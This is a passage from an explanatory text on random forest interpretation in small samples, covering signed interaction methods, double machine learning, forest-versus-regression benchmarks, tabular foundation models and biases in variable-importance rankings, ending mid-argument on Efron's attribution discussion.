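The confidence intervals in a φ-table treat the forest as fixed, so they leave out most of the uncertainty that matters to a scientist with a small sample. A different 100 patients would have produced a different forest. A single partial dependence curve or SHAP plot leaves out this uncertainty too. To see how much the direction varies, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on bootstrap samples, as Gong did with the hepatitis data, and count how often each sign appears.

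### Recording which branch each case takes

Some methods designed for forests attach signs to the branches of the trees, mainly to look for interactions. *Iterative Random Forests to detect predictive and stable high-order interactions* (2017) describes the original version, which doesn't use signs. That version fits forests that favour the more important features, searches for sets of features that often appear on the same paths, and repeats the search on bootstrap samples. A set's stability score is the share of bootstrap samples in which the search finds it.

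*Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018) adds the direction each path takes at a split. A path that goes to the low side of a split on albumin and the high side of a split on bilirubin ends in a leaf labelled "albumin −, bilirubin +". The algorithm looks for combinations that are common on the forest's paths and scores them for stability and for how accurately they predict the outcome.

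These signs show whether each feature is high or low, not whether the outcome rises or falls. For example, "Albumin −" means that albumin is low. To find the direction of the outcome, the researcher also needs to know the outcomes of the cases in the leaf. If most patients with low albumin and high bilirubin died, the combination is associated with a higher risk.

LocalLSSFind, the method that Vuk and colleagues developed, looks for the signed sets that matter to one particular case:

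1. Fit a forest and list the signed features on each path, ignoring splits that reduce impurity by less than a chosen amount. If a feature appears more than once on a path, use only its first split.
2. Calculate how often each signed set appears across the forest, on paths chosen by tossing a coin at every split.
3. Multiply this frequency by 2 for each feature in the set. A coin toss follows the right branch half the time, so a set of two features would otherwise score at most ¼.
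4. Keep the sets that score close to 1, and drop any that contain a smaller set that also qualifies.
5. Of these, keep the sets that appear on the chosen case's own path in nearly all the trees.

Vuk and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right sets if the outcome follows a threshold model:

$$\text{expected } y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j \times [\text{1 if every condition in set } j \text{ holds, otherwise 0}]$$

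Each condition requires a feature to be above or below some threshold. For example, a symptom score might be 10, plus 5 if albumin is low and bilirubin is high. For a patient who meets both conditions, the correct answer is "albumin −, bilirubin +". As the number of cases grows without limit, the probability that LocalLSSFind returns exactly the correct sets approaches one.

The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. The features must be independent of each other, and no feature may belong to more than one set. Every tree must use the full data set, whereas an ordinary forest trains each tree on a bootstrap sample. Splits must not be too lopsided, and the number of features considered at each split must grow in proportion to the total number of features. Vuk and colleagues expect the method to do worse as correlations between features increase.

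If a feature acts alone, its sign is ambiguous. Adding 5 points when albumin is low is the same as starting from 15 and subtracting 5 when albumin is high:

$$10 + 5 \times [\text{albumin low}] = 15 - 5 \times [\text{albumin high}]$$

Both signs are therefore correct for the model as a whole. For one patient, LocalLSSFind returns the sign that matches the patient's value, so "albumin −" only shows that this patient's albumin is low. The sign would be the same if low albumin reduced symptoms by 5 points. To find the direction of a feature's effect, the researcher has to compare the forest's predictions on the two sides of the threshold.

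The signs are more informative for interactions. Vuk and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS risk scores for 3,373 defendants. The forest gave two of them the same 84% probability of a high score. For a 35-year-old woman with 13 previous offences, the number of offences seemed to explain the prediction. For a 23-year-old man with four, the combination of youth and previous offences stood out. Across all defendants, the scores for the two signs of each feature hardly differed.

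There is little reason to expect this to work with 100 cases. The simulations used 1,000 or 10,000 cases and 20 features. When an interaction involved four features, using the case's own paths sometimes made the ranking worse, because few training cases shared such long paths. LocalLSSFind found the relevant interactions more often than TreeSHAP, but Vuk and colleagues had designed LocalLSSFind for the threshold model that generated the data.

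### Forests inside a partially linear model

Forests can also help to estimate a signed coefficient with a standard error. In a partially linear model, the feature of interest has a single coefficient *θ*, and the other features can affect the outcome in any way:

$$\text{pain} = \theta \times \text{dose} + g(\text{other features}) + \text{noise}$$

The researcher uses forests to remove the influence of the other features from both pain and dose. The usual name for this approach is double machine learning, and it works as follows:

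1. Divide the cases into parts, as in cross-validation, and set one part aside.
2. On the remaining cases, train one forest to predict pain and another to predict dose, both from the other features only.
3. For the cases set aside, subtract each prediction from the actual value. This gives the pain and the dose that the other features do not account for.
4. Repeat until every case has been set aside once, then regress the leftover pain on the leftover dose.

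The slope of this last regression is the estimate of *θ*:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum (\text{leftover dose}) \times (\text{leftover pain})}{\sum (\text{leftover dose})^2}$$

The regression also provides a standard error and a confidence interval. The sign of *θ* means the same as in an ordinary regression. The model assumes that the effect of dose is linear and the same for every patient, so it cannot describe a U-shaped effect or one that differs between patients.

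In the painkiller example, the leftover dose has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the forests are perfect, the standard error with 100 patients is about 0.17. An estimate of −0.2 would then have an interval from about −0.53 to 0.13, so the sign would still be uncertain. The study would need roughly 280 patients for the interval to exclude zero.

The theory behind the method allows for errors in the forests, but only in large samples. It usually requires the errors of both forests to shrink faster than *n* to the power of −¼ as the sample size *n* grows. At exactly this rate, an error would halve only when the sample became 16 times as large. Meeting this condition does not establish that 100 cases are enough.

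Forests trained on few cases tend to flatten relationships, because they average over patients who are not very similar. Suppose that both forests in the example capture only 80% of the slope of their outcome on severity. Some of severity's influence then remains in both the leftover dose and the leftover pain, and the estimate of *θ* moves from −0.2 to about −0.12, even with no random error. If the forests capture 60%, the estimate becomes +0.08. The standard error would not reflect this bias, because it measures only random variation.

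Gnasso's simulations provide some indirect evidence. He also fitted on some cases and estimated on others, but he estimated importance scores and used a model of the features' joint distribution instead of forests. With 500 cases and independent features, his 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rates for those two fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not fix the problem. Gnasso compares this to weak overlap in studies of cause and effect, which in the painkiller example would mean too few patients with similar injuries but different doses.

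The true relationships here are straight lines, so an ordinary regression of pain on dose and severity would have about the same standard error, without the bias from flattened slopes. Forests are worth adding only if severity's relationships with dose and pain are curved enough that forests would capture them better than a regression.

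## Do forests predict better than linear models when data are few?

Researchers who choose a forest over a regression give up signed coefficients, usually because they expect better predictions. Studies disagree about whether forests predict better when data are few, partly because they compare forests with different kinds of regression on different kinds of data. Since 2025, tabular foundation models have also been a strong alternative to both methods. These are neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables before they are used on real data.

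### What a small test can show

With 40 test cases, an accuracy of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

Testing two models on the same 40 cases helps, but the result depends on the cases where they disagree, as it did with the hepatitis data. If the forest alone is right about five cases and the regression alone about three, the forest's accuracy is five percentage points higher. Two equally good models that disagreed on eight cases would differ by at least this much 73% of the time. The smallest statistically significant difference is six cases to none, or 15 points. If the models disagreed on 15% of cases, a researcher would need about 1,300 test cases to reliably detect a real difference of three points, while Breiman's hepatitis comparison had 155 patients.

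Good evidence therefore has to come from many data sets. Couronné and colleagues treat each data set as one observation and calculate how many a comparison needs. If the difference in accuracy between two methods has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across data sets, a comparison needs 32 data sets to detect an average difference of five points and 197 to detect one of two points.

The comparison also has to be fair to both methods. Boulesteix and Schmid (2014) point out in *Machine learning versus statistical modeling* that forests have settings to adjust and regressions involve choices about features and interactions, so reporting only the best of several attempts can make either method look better than it is. An independent data set gives an unbiased estimate of the best model's performance, but few small studies have one.

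### Eight small chemical data sets

Dalmau, Sigman and Alegre-Requena (2025), in *Machine learning workflows beyond linear models in low-data regimes*, compared the methods on eight sets of 18 to 44 data points. Sigman is also a co-author of the advice, by Haas and colleagues, to be wary of flexible models on small chemical data sets. The new study tested linear regression against a random forest, a neural network and gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The procedure was:

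1. Set aside 20% of the cases, and at least four, as an external test set with outcomes spread evenly over the range.
2. Search automatically for the best settings for each of the three flexible methods, using the other cases. Linear regression has no settings to tune.
3. Measure each model's error in ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation.
4. Measure its error on the external test set.

The search in step 2 minimised the average of two errors, one from repeated cross-validation and one that measured extrapolation. For the second, the software sorted the cases by outcome, divided them into five groups, and predicted the highest and the lowest group from the rest. It used the worse of these two results.

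The table shows the errors from Dalmau and colleagues' supplement as percentages of the range of outcomes, so lower is better. It omits gradient boosting.

| Data set | Forest, cross-validation | Network, cross-validation | Linear, cross-validation | Forest, external test | Network, external test | Linear, external test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.5 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
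| B | 23.8 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| C | 18.9 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 12.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| D | 20.3 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 17.6 |
| E | 22.7 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| F | 23.6 | 18.2 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 15.5 |
| G | 10.9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| H | 23.1 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Average | 20.7 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

In cross-validation, the forest did worse than linear regression on all eight data sets. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win on all eight about once in 128 times. The neural network matched or beat linear regression on four data sets (D, E, F and H).

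On the external test sets, Dalmau and colleagues count five wins for flexible models (A, C, F, G and H), but the network only tied with linear regression on G. The forest came first only on H, where it tied with gradient boosting, and it beat linear regression only on F and H. Each test set had only four to nine cases (a fifth of 18 to 44), which may be why the network's error on D rose from 17.4% in cross-validation to 29.0% on the test set, while its error on A fell from 16.7% to 6.3%.

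Dalmau and colleagues conclude that chemists should consider flexible models alongside linear regression. Their results support this for neural networks but not for forests. However, the results may be too favourable to linear regression, because the descriptors came from earlier papers that had used them in linear models. A chemist who started with a long list of untested descriptors might get a different result.

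The tuning may also have put the forest at a disadvantage. Half of the error that guided the search came from extrapolation, which forests do badly whatever their settings. Dalmau and colleagues note that the search could have picked settings that improved extrapolation slightly but made ordinary predictions worse. They also tried tuning without the extrapolation term, and report that including it gave better models overall because it prevented some large errors. Their search allowed between 10 and 100 trees, fewer than the usual 500. When they added three larger data sets, the forest's higher errors were no longer a serious limitation.

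For data set H, they checked whether the neural network had learned the same directions as a published linear regression. The outcome was the logarithm of a reaction rate. The regression had four standardised descriptors:

- an electronic property of one carbon atom (−1.37)
- the width of the amine, one of the starting materials (−0.85)
- the crowding around the carbon atom (−0.71)
- the vibration frequency of a carbon–oxygen bond (+0.63).

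The network's SHAP values matched the regression in the direction and ranking of all four descriptors. The two models also predicted new molecules almost equally well, with errors of 5.32 and 5.31 in the units of the reaction rate. A chemist would have learned the same directions from either model, and the regression is easier to report. The check covered one data set and a network, not a forest, so it doesn't show that a forest's directions would also match.

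### Steps and extrapolation

A forest predicts by averaging the outcomes of training cases, so its predictions always stay between the lowest and highest outcomes in its training data. A linear model can predict values outside that range.

Suppose ten cases have *x* values from 1 to 10 and the outcome equals *x*. A researcher leaves out the case at 10 and trains a linear regression and a random forest on the other nine. The regression predicts 10, which is correct. If the forest's trees split down to single cases, the case at 10 lands in the same leaf as the highest case in each tree's bootstrap sample. That is the case at 9 in about 65% of trees and a lower one in the rest, so the forest predicts about 8.5. With 100 cases spread evenly over the same range, a forest would miss the highest one by about 0.14.

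The same problem affects predictions inside the range, because a tree's predictions change in steps. With few cases the steps are large, and averaging many trees only partly smooths them. Small data sets also have a large share of their cases at the edges of the range. With 30 cases and five features, up to ten cases could have the highest or lowest value of some feature.

In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023) measured how much extrapolation matters on nine scientific data sets. They compared forests and neural networks with a linear regression on one composite feature. Software built this feature by multiplying powers and logarithms of the original features. It tried 500,000 combinations and kept the one most strongly correlated with the outcome in a separate validation set. In one formula for the strength of concrete,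 cement and age were in the numerator and water and fine aggregate were in the denominator, so a reader could still see how each ingredient affected the result.

The researchers tested interpolation by dividing the cases at random. They tested extrapolation by grouping similar cases into clusters and holding out whole clusters. Errors are in standard deviations of the outcome:

| Test | Linear regression | Forests and neural networks | Splits that the forest or network won |
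|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The flexible models lost most of their advantage when predicting unfamiliar cases, though no method extrapolated well. The large gap in interpolation is weak evidence about small samples, because six of the nine data sets had between 985 and 4,175 cases. The other three had 158 to 243. On the smallest, with the weights of 158 fish, the linear model was about as accurate as the others in interpolation and almost always better in extrapolation. Weight depends closely on a product of a fish's dimensions, so this task suited the composite feature unusually well.

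A chemist who predicts the behaviour of a new family of catalysts is extrapolating, as is a doctor who applies a model to a different kind of patient. Cross-validation with random folds tends to overstate how well a forest would predict in these cases.

Forests can also miss combinations of features. In *Examples of models under which the random forest algorithm performs badly*, Ferreira (2019) constructed outcomes that depend on whether two features match, so that neither feature is predictive alone. Each split in a tree uses only one feature, so the tree tends to split on other features instead. Ferreira found a clear gap between forests and the best possible predictions even in very large samples. But a linear regression would miss the same pattern unless the researcher added the right interaction.

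### Where forests win

Comparisons on more varied data favour forests. Couronné and colleagues compared a forest at its default settings with ordinary logistic regression on 243 data sets with two-class outcomes. The forest was more accurate on 69% of them. Its average accuracy was 85.4%, against 82.6% for the regression. Where the regression was more accurate, the margin was small.

The size of the forest's advantage correlated significantly with the number of features but not with the number of cases. The difference was negligible when there was fewer than one feature per 100 cases and large when there was at least one per ten. Forests did relatively badly with fewer than five features. A study with 100 patients and 15 features would therefore fall in the range where the forest had the clearest advantage.

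Much of this is probably because Couronné and colleagues deliberately used standard logistic regression, which estimates coefficients without a penalty and overfits when it has many features and few cases. Researchers can instead use penalised regression. Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients towards zero, and the lasso shrinks some to exactly zero, which removes those features. The remaining coefficients keep their signs in both methods. Couronné and colleagues tried a ridge penalty on only one data set, with 876 sites where plant cells may edit their RNA. Ridge regression was right 72.8% of the time, the forest 72.9% and standard logistic regression 72.2%.

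*Don't dismiss logistic regression* (2020) found a similar pattern on 277 data sets with 50 to 2,500 cases and 5 to 110 features. The average AUC was 0.86 for forests and 0.78 for logistic regression, a wider gap than in the full collection of 556 data sets, where the averages were 0.87 and 0.81. Both studies took their data from OpenML, a public repository, so they probably share many data sets. This comparison also used a basic regression, and the paper argues for finding the important interactions and adding them to the regression instead of abandoning it.

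These results are consistent with the chemical study. The chemists had a few numerical descriptors that earlier researchers had chosen for linear models, while the basic regression in the OpenML comparisons used whatever features the table contained. A forest is most likely to predict better than a linear model when nobody has selected or transformed the features.

### Why averaging helps with noisy data

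Forests also have a built-in protection against noise. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, trace it to the random choice of features at each split. They measure a model's flexibility by its degrees of freedom:

$$\text{degrees of freedom} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_i,\ y_i)$$

Here *σ*² is the variance of the noise, *y*ᵢ is the outcome of training case *i*, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's prediction for it. The covariances are large when the predictions closely follow the noise in the training outcomes. For an ordinary linear regression, the degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients. Mentch and Zhou found that forests have fewer degrees of freedom when fewer features are available at each split.

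They then compared ordinary forests with bagging, which averages trees that can use every feature at every split. Forests predicted better when the data were noisy, but bagging predicted better once the signal was strong enough. In simulations with 50 and with 500 cases, the best number of features to consider at each split rose with the strength of the signal. Limiting the features considered at each split is more useful for noisy outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, than for precise laboratory measurements.

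In another experiment, not designed to compare forests with linear models, Mentch and Zhou averaged many linear regressions. They built each regression by adding one feature at a time, each time choosing from a random subset. With noisy data and few features, the averaged model could predict better than the lasso. The average of linear equations is also linear, so a researcher can get some of the benefit of a forest's randomness and still have a signed coefficient for every feature.

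*Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) disputes part of the explanation based on degrees of freedom, because they do not always correspond to how well a forest predicts. Measuring how a model fits its training data may not be enough to explain how it predicts new cases.

### How many cases each method needs

Medical statisticians often judge sample size by events per variable, the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of features. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, studied how accuracy changes with this ratio. They copied the records of three groups of 1,282 to 3,181 patients to make larger artificial groups. They generated new outcomes from each of five kinds of model, including a logistic regression and a forest, then fitted all five to samples of 200 or more patients.

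Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Forests needed more. Even with over 200 events per variable, their AUC was usually much higher on the training cases than on new cases. The researchers concluded that doctors should use forests and similar methods only with very large data sets.

The evidence from van der Ploeg and colleagues doesn't fully support this advice. A forest of deep trees fits its training cases almost perfectly, so a gap between training and test results is normal and does not mean that the forest predicts new cases badly. They report that forests and logistic regressions had similar accuracy on new cases, and that each did better when the same kind of model had generated the outcomes. In the largest samples from the head and neck cancer data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.797 and the forest 0.784 when a logistic regression had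 generated the outcomes. When a forest had generated them, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.880 and the forest 0.929.

The requirement for logistic regression is also hard to meet. At 20 events per variable, a model with ten features needs 200 events. A study of 100 patients in which 30 had the outcome would have enough events for only one feature. Van der Ploeg and colleagues expect any method to produce a poor model when the data set is very small.

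Researchers can simulate a planned study to calculate the sample size each method needs, rather than rely on one ratio for every study. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (2026) describes how to do this. Its worked example, with nine predictors, covers ordinary and penalised logistic regression, forests and gradient boosting.

### Leakage can exaggerate a forest's advantage

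Leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into training. It inflates measured accuracy, sometimes more for a forest than for a regression. In research on predicting civil wars, leakage produced the apparent advantage of forests over logistic regression.

Choosing features before cross-validation is a common reason that models seem to predict better than they do. Suppose a researcher has 50 cases and 1,000 features that are pure noise. About 50 of these features will correlate significantly with the outcome at the 5% level by chance. If the researcher keeps the best ten and then cross-validates a model, it will seem to predict well because the test folds were already used to choose the features. To avoid this, the researcher has to select features, fill in missing values and tune the model separately within each training set.

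Repeated records cause a different problem when one of a patient's visits is in the training set and another is in the test set. A deep tree can identify the patient by an unusual combination of age, weight and blood pressure, and copy the outcome from the training visit. A regression with five coefficients is much less able to do this. The copied records in van der Ploeg and colleagues' simulations may have helped the forest in this way, since copies of one patient could be in both the training and test sets. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* (2026) avoided the problem by keeping all of a patient's records in the same fold.

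### Tabular foundation models

The Parkinson's study also tested TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. With ten features, it had an average AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.787 for the forest and 0.728 for logistic regression. The results varied by 0.05 to 0.10 between folds, and the researchers say the sample was too small for firm conclusions about which model was best.

Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a method for tables of up to 10,000 cases, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables generated from randomly constructed systems of cause and effect. A researcher gives it cases with known outcomes along with the new cases, and it returns predictions without further training. A forest learns only from the researcher's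 100 cases, while TabPFN also uses what it learned about relationships in the artificial tables.

This prior learning can help a lot when data are few. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), van Leeuwen and van Erp tested foundation models of this kind on fewer than 500 cases. In simulations, the models were competitive even with statistical models that had the correct equation and strong advance information about its coefficients. On samples from real data sets, they predicted both numerical outcomes and classes better than traditional regression and tree-based methods did.

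*TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a rival foundation model, includes a test with 16 cases for training and tuning. The table shows average ranks over 101 data sets with two classes and 119 with numerical outcomes, where lower ranks are better.

| Method | Two classes | Numerical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5, with extra training on real data | 4.00 | 4.18 |
| TabICLv2 | 4.11 | 5.02 |
| Extra-trees, a more random kind of forest | 4.49 | 5.52 |
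| Random forest | 4.91 | 6.22 |
| Gradient boosting, three versions | 6.07 to 6.76 | 7.45 to 8.61 |

Forests were not far behind the foundation models and clearly ahead of gradient boosting. But no method predicts well from only 16 cases. In a separate test on nine data sets, TabICLv2's average accuracy was 59% with 16 training cases and 66% with 64.

Results differ on larger medical data sets. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with 12 older methods on 12 tasks. TabPFN did worse than the best older method on ten of them, though most differences in AUC were within 0.02. The best method was usually some form of gradient boosting. A random forest was best on one task, and logistic regression was best on none. The smallest data set had 788 patients, so these results are little evidence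 about studies of 100. The comparison also put TabPFN at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked the best of the 12 older methods for each task after seeing the results. Boulesteix and Schmid warn about this kind of selection.

Foundation models may offer less of an advantage as real data accumulate. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with a gradient boosting program on 14 loan-default data sets. TabPFN-3 had the higher AUC on 13 of them, and its relative advantage shrank by about 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in cases. The paper treats this trend as descriptive, because the data sets differed in many other ways.

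The technology is also changing quickly. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (November 2026) used versions 3 and 3.5, both newer than the version in Shaktah and colleagues' comparison. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists 98 published uses in one application area, with examples ranging from liver disease to drug discovery. The list shows that scientists are adopting these models, but it is weak evidence of how often they outperform other methods, because a developer collected it from successful uses.

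For researchers with small samples, foundation models weaken the case for forests more than the case for regression. Researchers who follow Breiman's advice to learn from the most accurate model may now choose TabPFN instead of a forest. Like a forest, TabPFN has no signed coefficients, but it also has no splits to inspect, so researchers have to compute each feature's direction from the model's predictions. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) cites work on interpreting these models and on using them to compute conditional SHAP values, the version that can give a helpful painkiller a positive sign.

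A foundation model can still help a researcher who wants coefficients. If it predicts clearly better than a penalised regression on the same folds, the regression is probably missing a curve or an interaction, and its signs may be misleading. If the two are about equally accurate, there is no evidence that choosing the regression for its signs reduces accuracy. With 40 cases, however, the regression could be several points worse without the test showing it.

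## Can importance rankings be trusted in small samples?

A ranking without signs would still be useful if it put the right features at the top, because a researcher could find each one's direction by another method. But a feature's rank also depends on how many values it can take, which other features are in the dataset and, when there are few cases, chance.

### Features with many possible splits

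A tree picks the best split it can find, so a feature with many possible splits is more likely to look useful by chance. A yes-or-no feature can divide the cases in only one way. A feature with *k* unordered categories, such as hospital ward, can divide them in 2^(*k*−1) − 1 ways, which is 7 for four categories and 524,287 for twenty. A numerical feature with 120 different values has 119 possible thresholds.

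In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) measured bias in Gini importance on simulated data sets of 120 cases with a two-class outcome. One feature was numerical, and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the outcome, all five should have had the same average importance, but the numerical feature and the features with many categories scored much higher.

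The researchers then made the two-category feature predictive, so that the outcome was positive for 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other. Its average Gini importance rose only slightly, and it still did not stand out in the ranking.

A rough calculation shows how a noise feature can separate the cases nearly as well as the real feature. A feature with 20 categories has about six cases in each. If the outcome is a coin toss, some categories will have more positive cases than others by chance. A tree that separates the ten categories with the highest share of positive cases from the other ten gets groups that are about 66% and 34% positive, compared with 70% and 30% for the real feature. The tree can also split on the noise feature again further down.

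Permutation importance is fairer because it uses out-of-bag cases, where a split that fit the training cases by chance has no advantage. Noise features therefore score about zero on average. But Strobl and colleagues found that scores varied more between data sets for noise features with many categories. Trees chose these features more often and nearer the top, so shuffling them affected more cases. In a single data set, one of them could easily outrank the predictive feature.

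The table shows how often the real feature had the highest permutation importance of the five. Guessing would give 20%.

| Positive cases in the two categories | Ordinary forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

The corrected forest, which is the function cforest in the R package party, differs from an ordinary one in two ways:

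- It chooses the feature for each split with a significance test that allows for the number of categories.
- It trains each tree on 63.2% of the cases, drawn without replacement. The repeated cases in a bootstrap sample exaggerate chance associations, especially for features with many categories.

The correction removes the bias but cannot compensate for weak data. With shares of 45% and 55%, even the corrected forest ranked a noise feature first in 63% of the data sets.

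The bias also affects larger samples. DataScience+'s *Random forest variable importance in R*, an AI-written post with code included, describes a forest that predicts the energy use of 2,583 Chicago buildings from five real features and four columns of random values. A random column with 50 categories ranked second of the nine on impurity importance, ahead of the buildings' size, age and location, and did so again with each of eight random seeds. It ranked eighth on permutation importance. The R package randomForest reports only the impurity score unless the user asks for both.

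*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduced a corrected impurity score that is almost as fast to compute as the standard one. It subtracts the importance that a shuffled copy of the feature would have had. This removes the advantage of having many categories, but the software issues a warning that the correction may fail if the software has re-ordered unordered categories. With that re-ordering, the random column still ranked third in the Chicago data, so permutation importance was the safer choice.

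### Features that overlap

Random forests can split importance among correlated features. Suppose two features with a variance of 1 are nearly interchangeable, and a forest divides a coefficient of 3 equally between them. Shuffling one gives a permutation importance of 2 × 1.5² = 4.5, whereas a single feature with the full coefficient would score 18. An unrelated feature with the same variance and a coefficient of 2 scores 8, so it ranks above both.

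Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau (2008), in *Random Forests: some methodological insights*, tested how near-duplicate features affect importance scores. They used simulated data with 100 cases and 200 features, six of which were related to the outcome, and added 20 near-copies of the strongest feature, each correlated with it at 0.9. The highest score among the strongest feature, its copies and two related features fell to about a third of its earlier value, while the other three features related to the outcome kept their scores. A researcher who measures the same thing in several ways can therefore push it down the ranking.

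A feature with no effect can also rank high because it is correlated with one that has an effect. *Party on!* (Strobl, 2009) uses artificial data on 200 schoolchildren whose reading scores depend on age and on whether they are native speakers. Shoe size has no effect on the scores, but older children have bigger feet. Even in a corrected forest, shoe size ranks above being a native speaker.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) identifies two reasons why correlated features receive inflated importance. First, trees tend to split on them as substitutes for other features, such as shoe size in place of age. Second, shuffling a feature breaks its connection with the other features as well as with the outcome, so a seven-year-old may end up with a twelve-year-old's shoe size. As with partial dependence, the forest has to extrapolate to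 these unrealistic cases, and some of the rise in error comes from that extrapolation rather than from the loss of useful information.

Checking for correlations is not enough to rule this out. In *Dependence of Variable Importance in Random Forests*, Grömping simulated four uncorrelated features in two ways. In one version the cases filled a cube aligned with the axes, and in the other a rotated cube. The strongest feature had a higher average importance in the aligned cube. In a rotated cube, an extreme value of one feature limits the values the others can take, even though the features are uncorrelated.

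### Measuring a feature given the others

Conditional permutation, which Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008, exchanges values only between similar cases. For shoe size, it works as follows:

1. Find the other features that are associated with shoe size, such as age.
2. Divide the children into groups at the thresholds where the tree splits on those features.
3. Shuffle shoe sizes within each group, so that children swap only with others of about the same age.
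4. Measure the rise in error, and average it over the trees.

On the reading data, this corrected the order:

| Feature | Ordinary permutation | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 74.5 | 44.4 |
| Shoe size | 18.0 | 1.1 |
| Native speaker | 12.6 | 11.2 |

Strobl points out that a linear regression including age would also have found that shoe size had no effect. However, these data came from a linear model, so they suited a regression.

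Small samples limit conditional permutation because the groups it shuffles within become tiny. With 100 cases, each tree has about 37 out of bag. Splitting these at one threshold on each of three associated features would create eight groups of fewer than five cases on average. Shuffling a group of one changes nothing, so a feature may get a low score simply because there are too few similar cases to swap.

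Refitting avoids impossible cases. The researcher removes a feature, trains a new forest and measures how much worse it predicts. This takes little time with 100 cases and 20 features, but the new forest may predict almost as well if another feature carries similar information. Removing either ascites or albumin from the hepatitis data might make little difference because the other would remain. Removing both would show their joint importance, but not how to divide it between them.

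Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test of whether ordinary permutation scores are reliable enough to use. It measures how far the forest has to extrapolate when one feature is shuffled:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest. This column is independent of every other feature, so it serves as a baseline.
2. Shuffle the feature of interest. In each tree, find the leaf that each altered case reaches, and measure the case's distance from the training cases in that leaf. Average these distances over the trees.
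3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline column instead.
4. Compare the two distances for each case. To see whether the average difference could be due to chance, swap the two labels at random within each case many times.

A low p-value means that shuffling the feature creates cases unusually far from the training data. In simulations with 500 cases, two strongly dependent features had p-values of about 0.0001, while the independent features had median p-values above 0.5. In another simulation, with six correlated features and two independent ones, ordinary permutation importance ranked the independent features last and conditional permutation ranked them first.

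The test gives a warning but does not correct the scores. It also fails when there are many features, because distances between cases become too similar to compare. Foote and Krizanc found that, with 50 to 150 cases, the test lost its power as the number of features rose from 10 towards 250. Before using it on gene data, they had to combine 630 genes into seven composite features. Even then, they had only 34 test cases and could not expect a clear result.

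### Removing the most important genes

In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) tested whether a forest needs the features it ranks highly. His data recorded the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without. A forest trained on half of the men made one error on the other 51. Over 100 random splits, the most common result was two errors, and Efron estimated the error rate at 3.7%.

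The forest had used 348 genes. Efron removed the highest-ranked gene, trained a new forest and counted its errors on the same test set. He then repeated this with more of the top genes removed:

| Genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 51 men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The new forest used 364 genes, none of them among the original 348, and made no errors. When Efron removed those 364 as well, a third forest made one error.

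With 51 test cases, the experiment cannot show whether removing genes had a small effect on accuracy. A forest with no errors on 51 men could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. But a large loss would have been obvious, and there was none. The first ranking therefore did not identify genes that the forest needed, and a biologist would have had no reason to study its top ten rather than many other genes.

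A score of zero was not evidence against a gene either. By the usual rule, each split considers about 78 of the 6,033 genes, chosen at random. With few cases, each tree makes few splits, so many useful genes may never be used in one.

Comparing patients with controls one gene at a time did link some individual genes to the disease. Using all 102 men, Efron identified 29 genes for which the estimated probability of no real difference was 20% or less. These comparisons also show whether each gene was more or less active in patients, which the forest's scores do not.

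### Why attribution needs more real features

Efron argues that prediction is easier than estimation or attribution. With 25 measurements from a normal distribution, the median has 57% more squared error than the sample average when used to estimate the true mean. It has only 2% more when used to predict the next measurement, because most of that error comes from variation in the new measurement. An inefficient method can therefore still predict well.

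His main argument is about how many real features each task needs. Suppose *N*₁ genes differ between patients and controls by the same modest amount, and *N*₀ genes do not differ.

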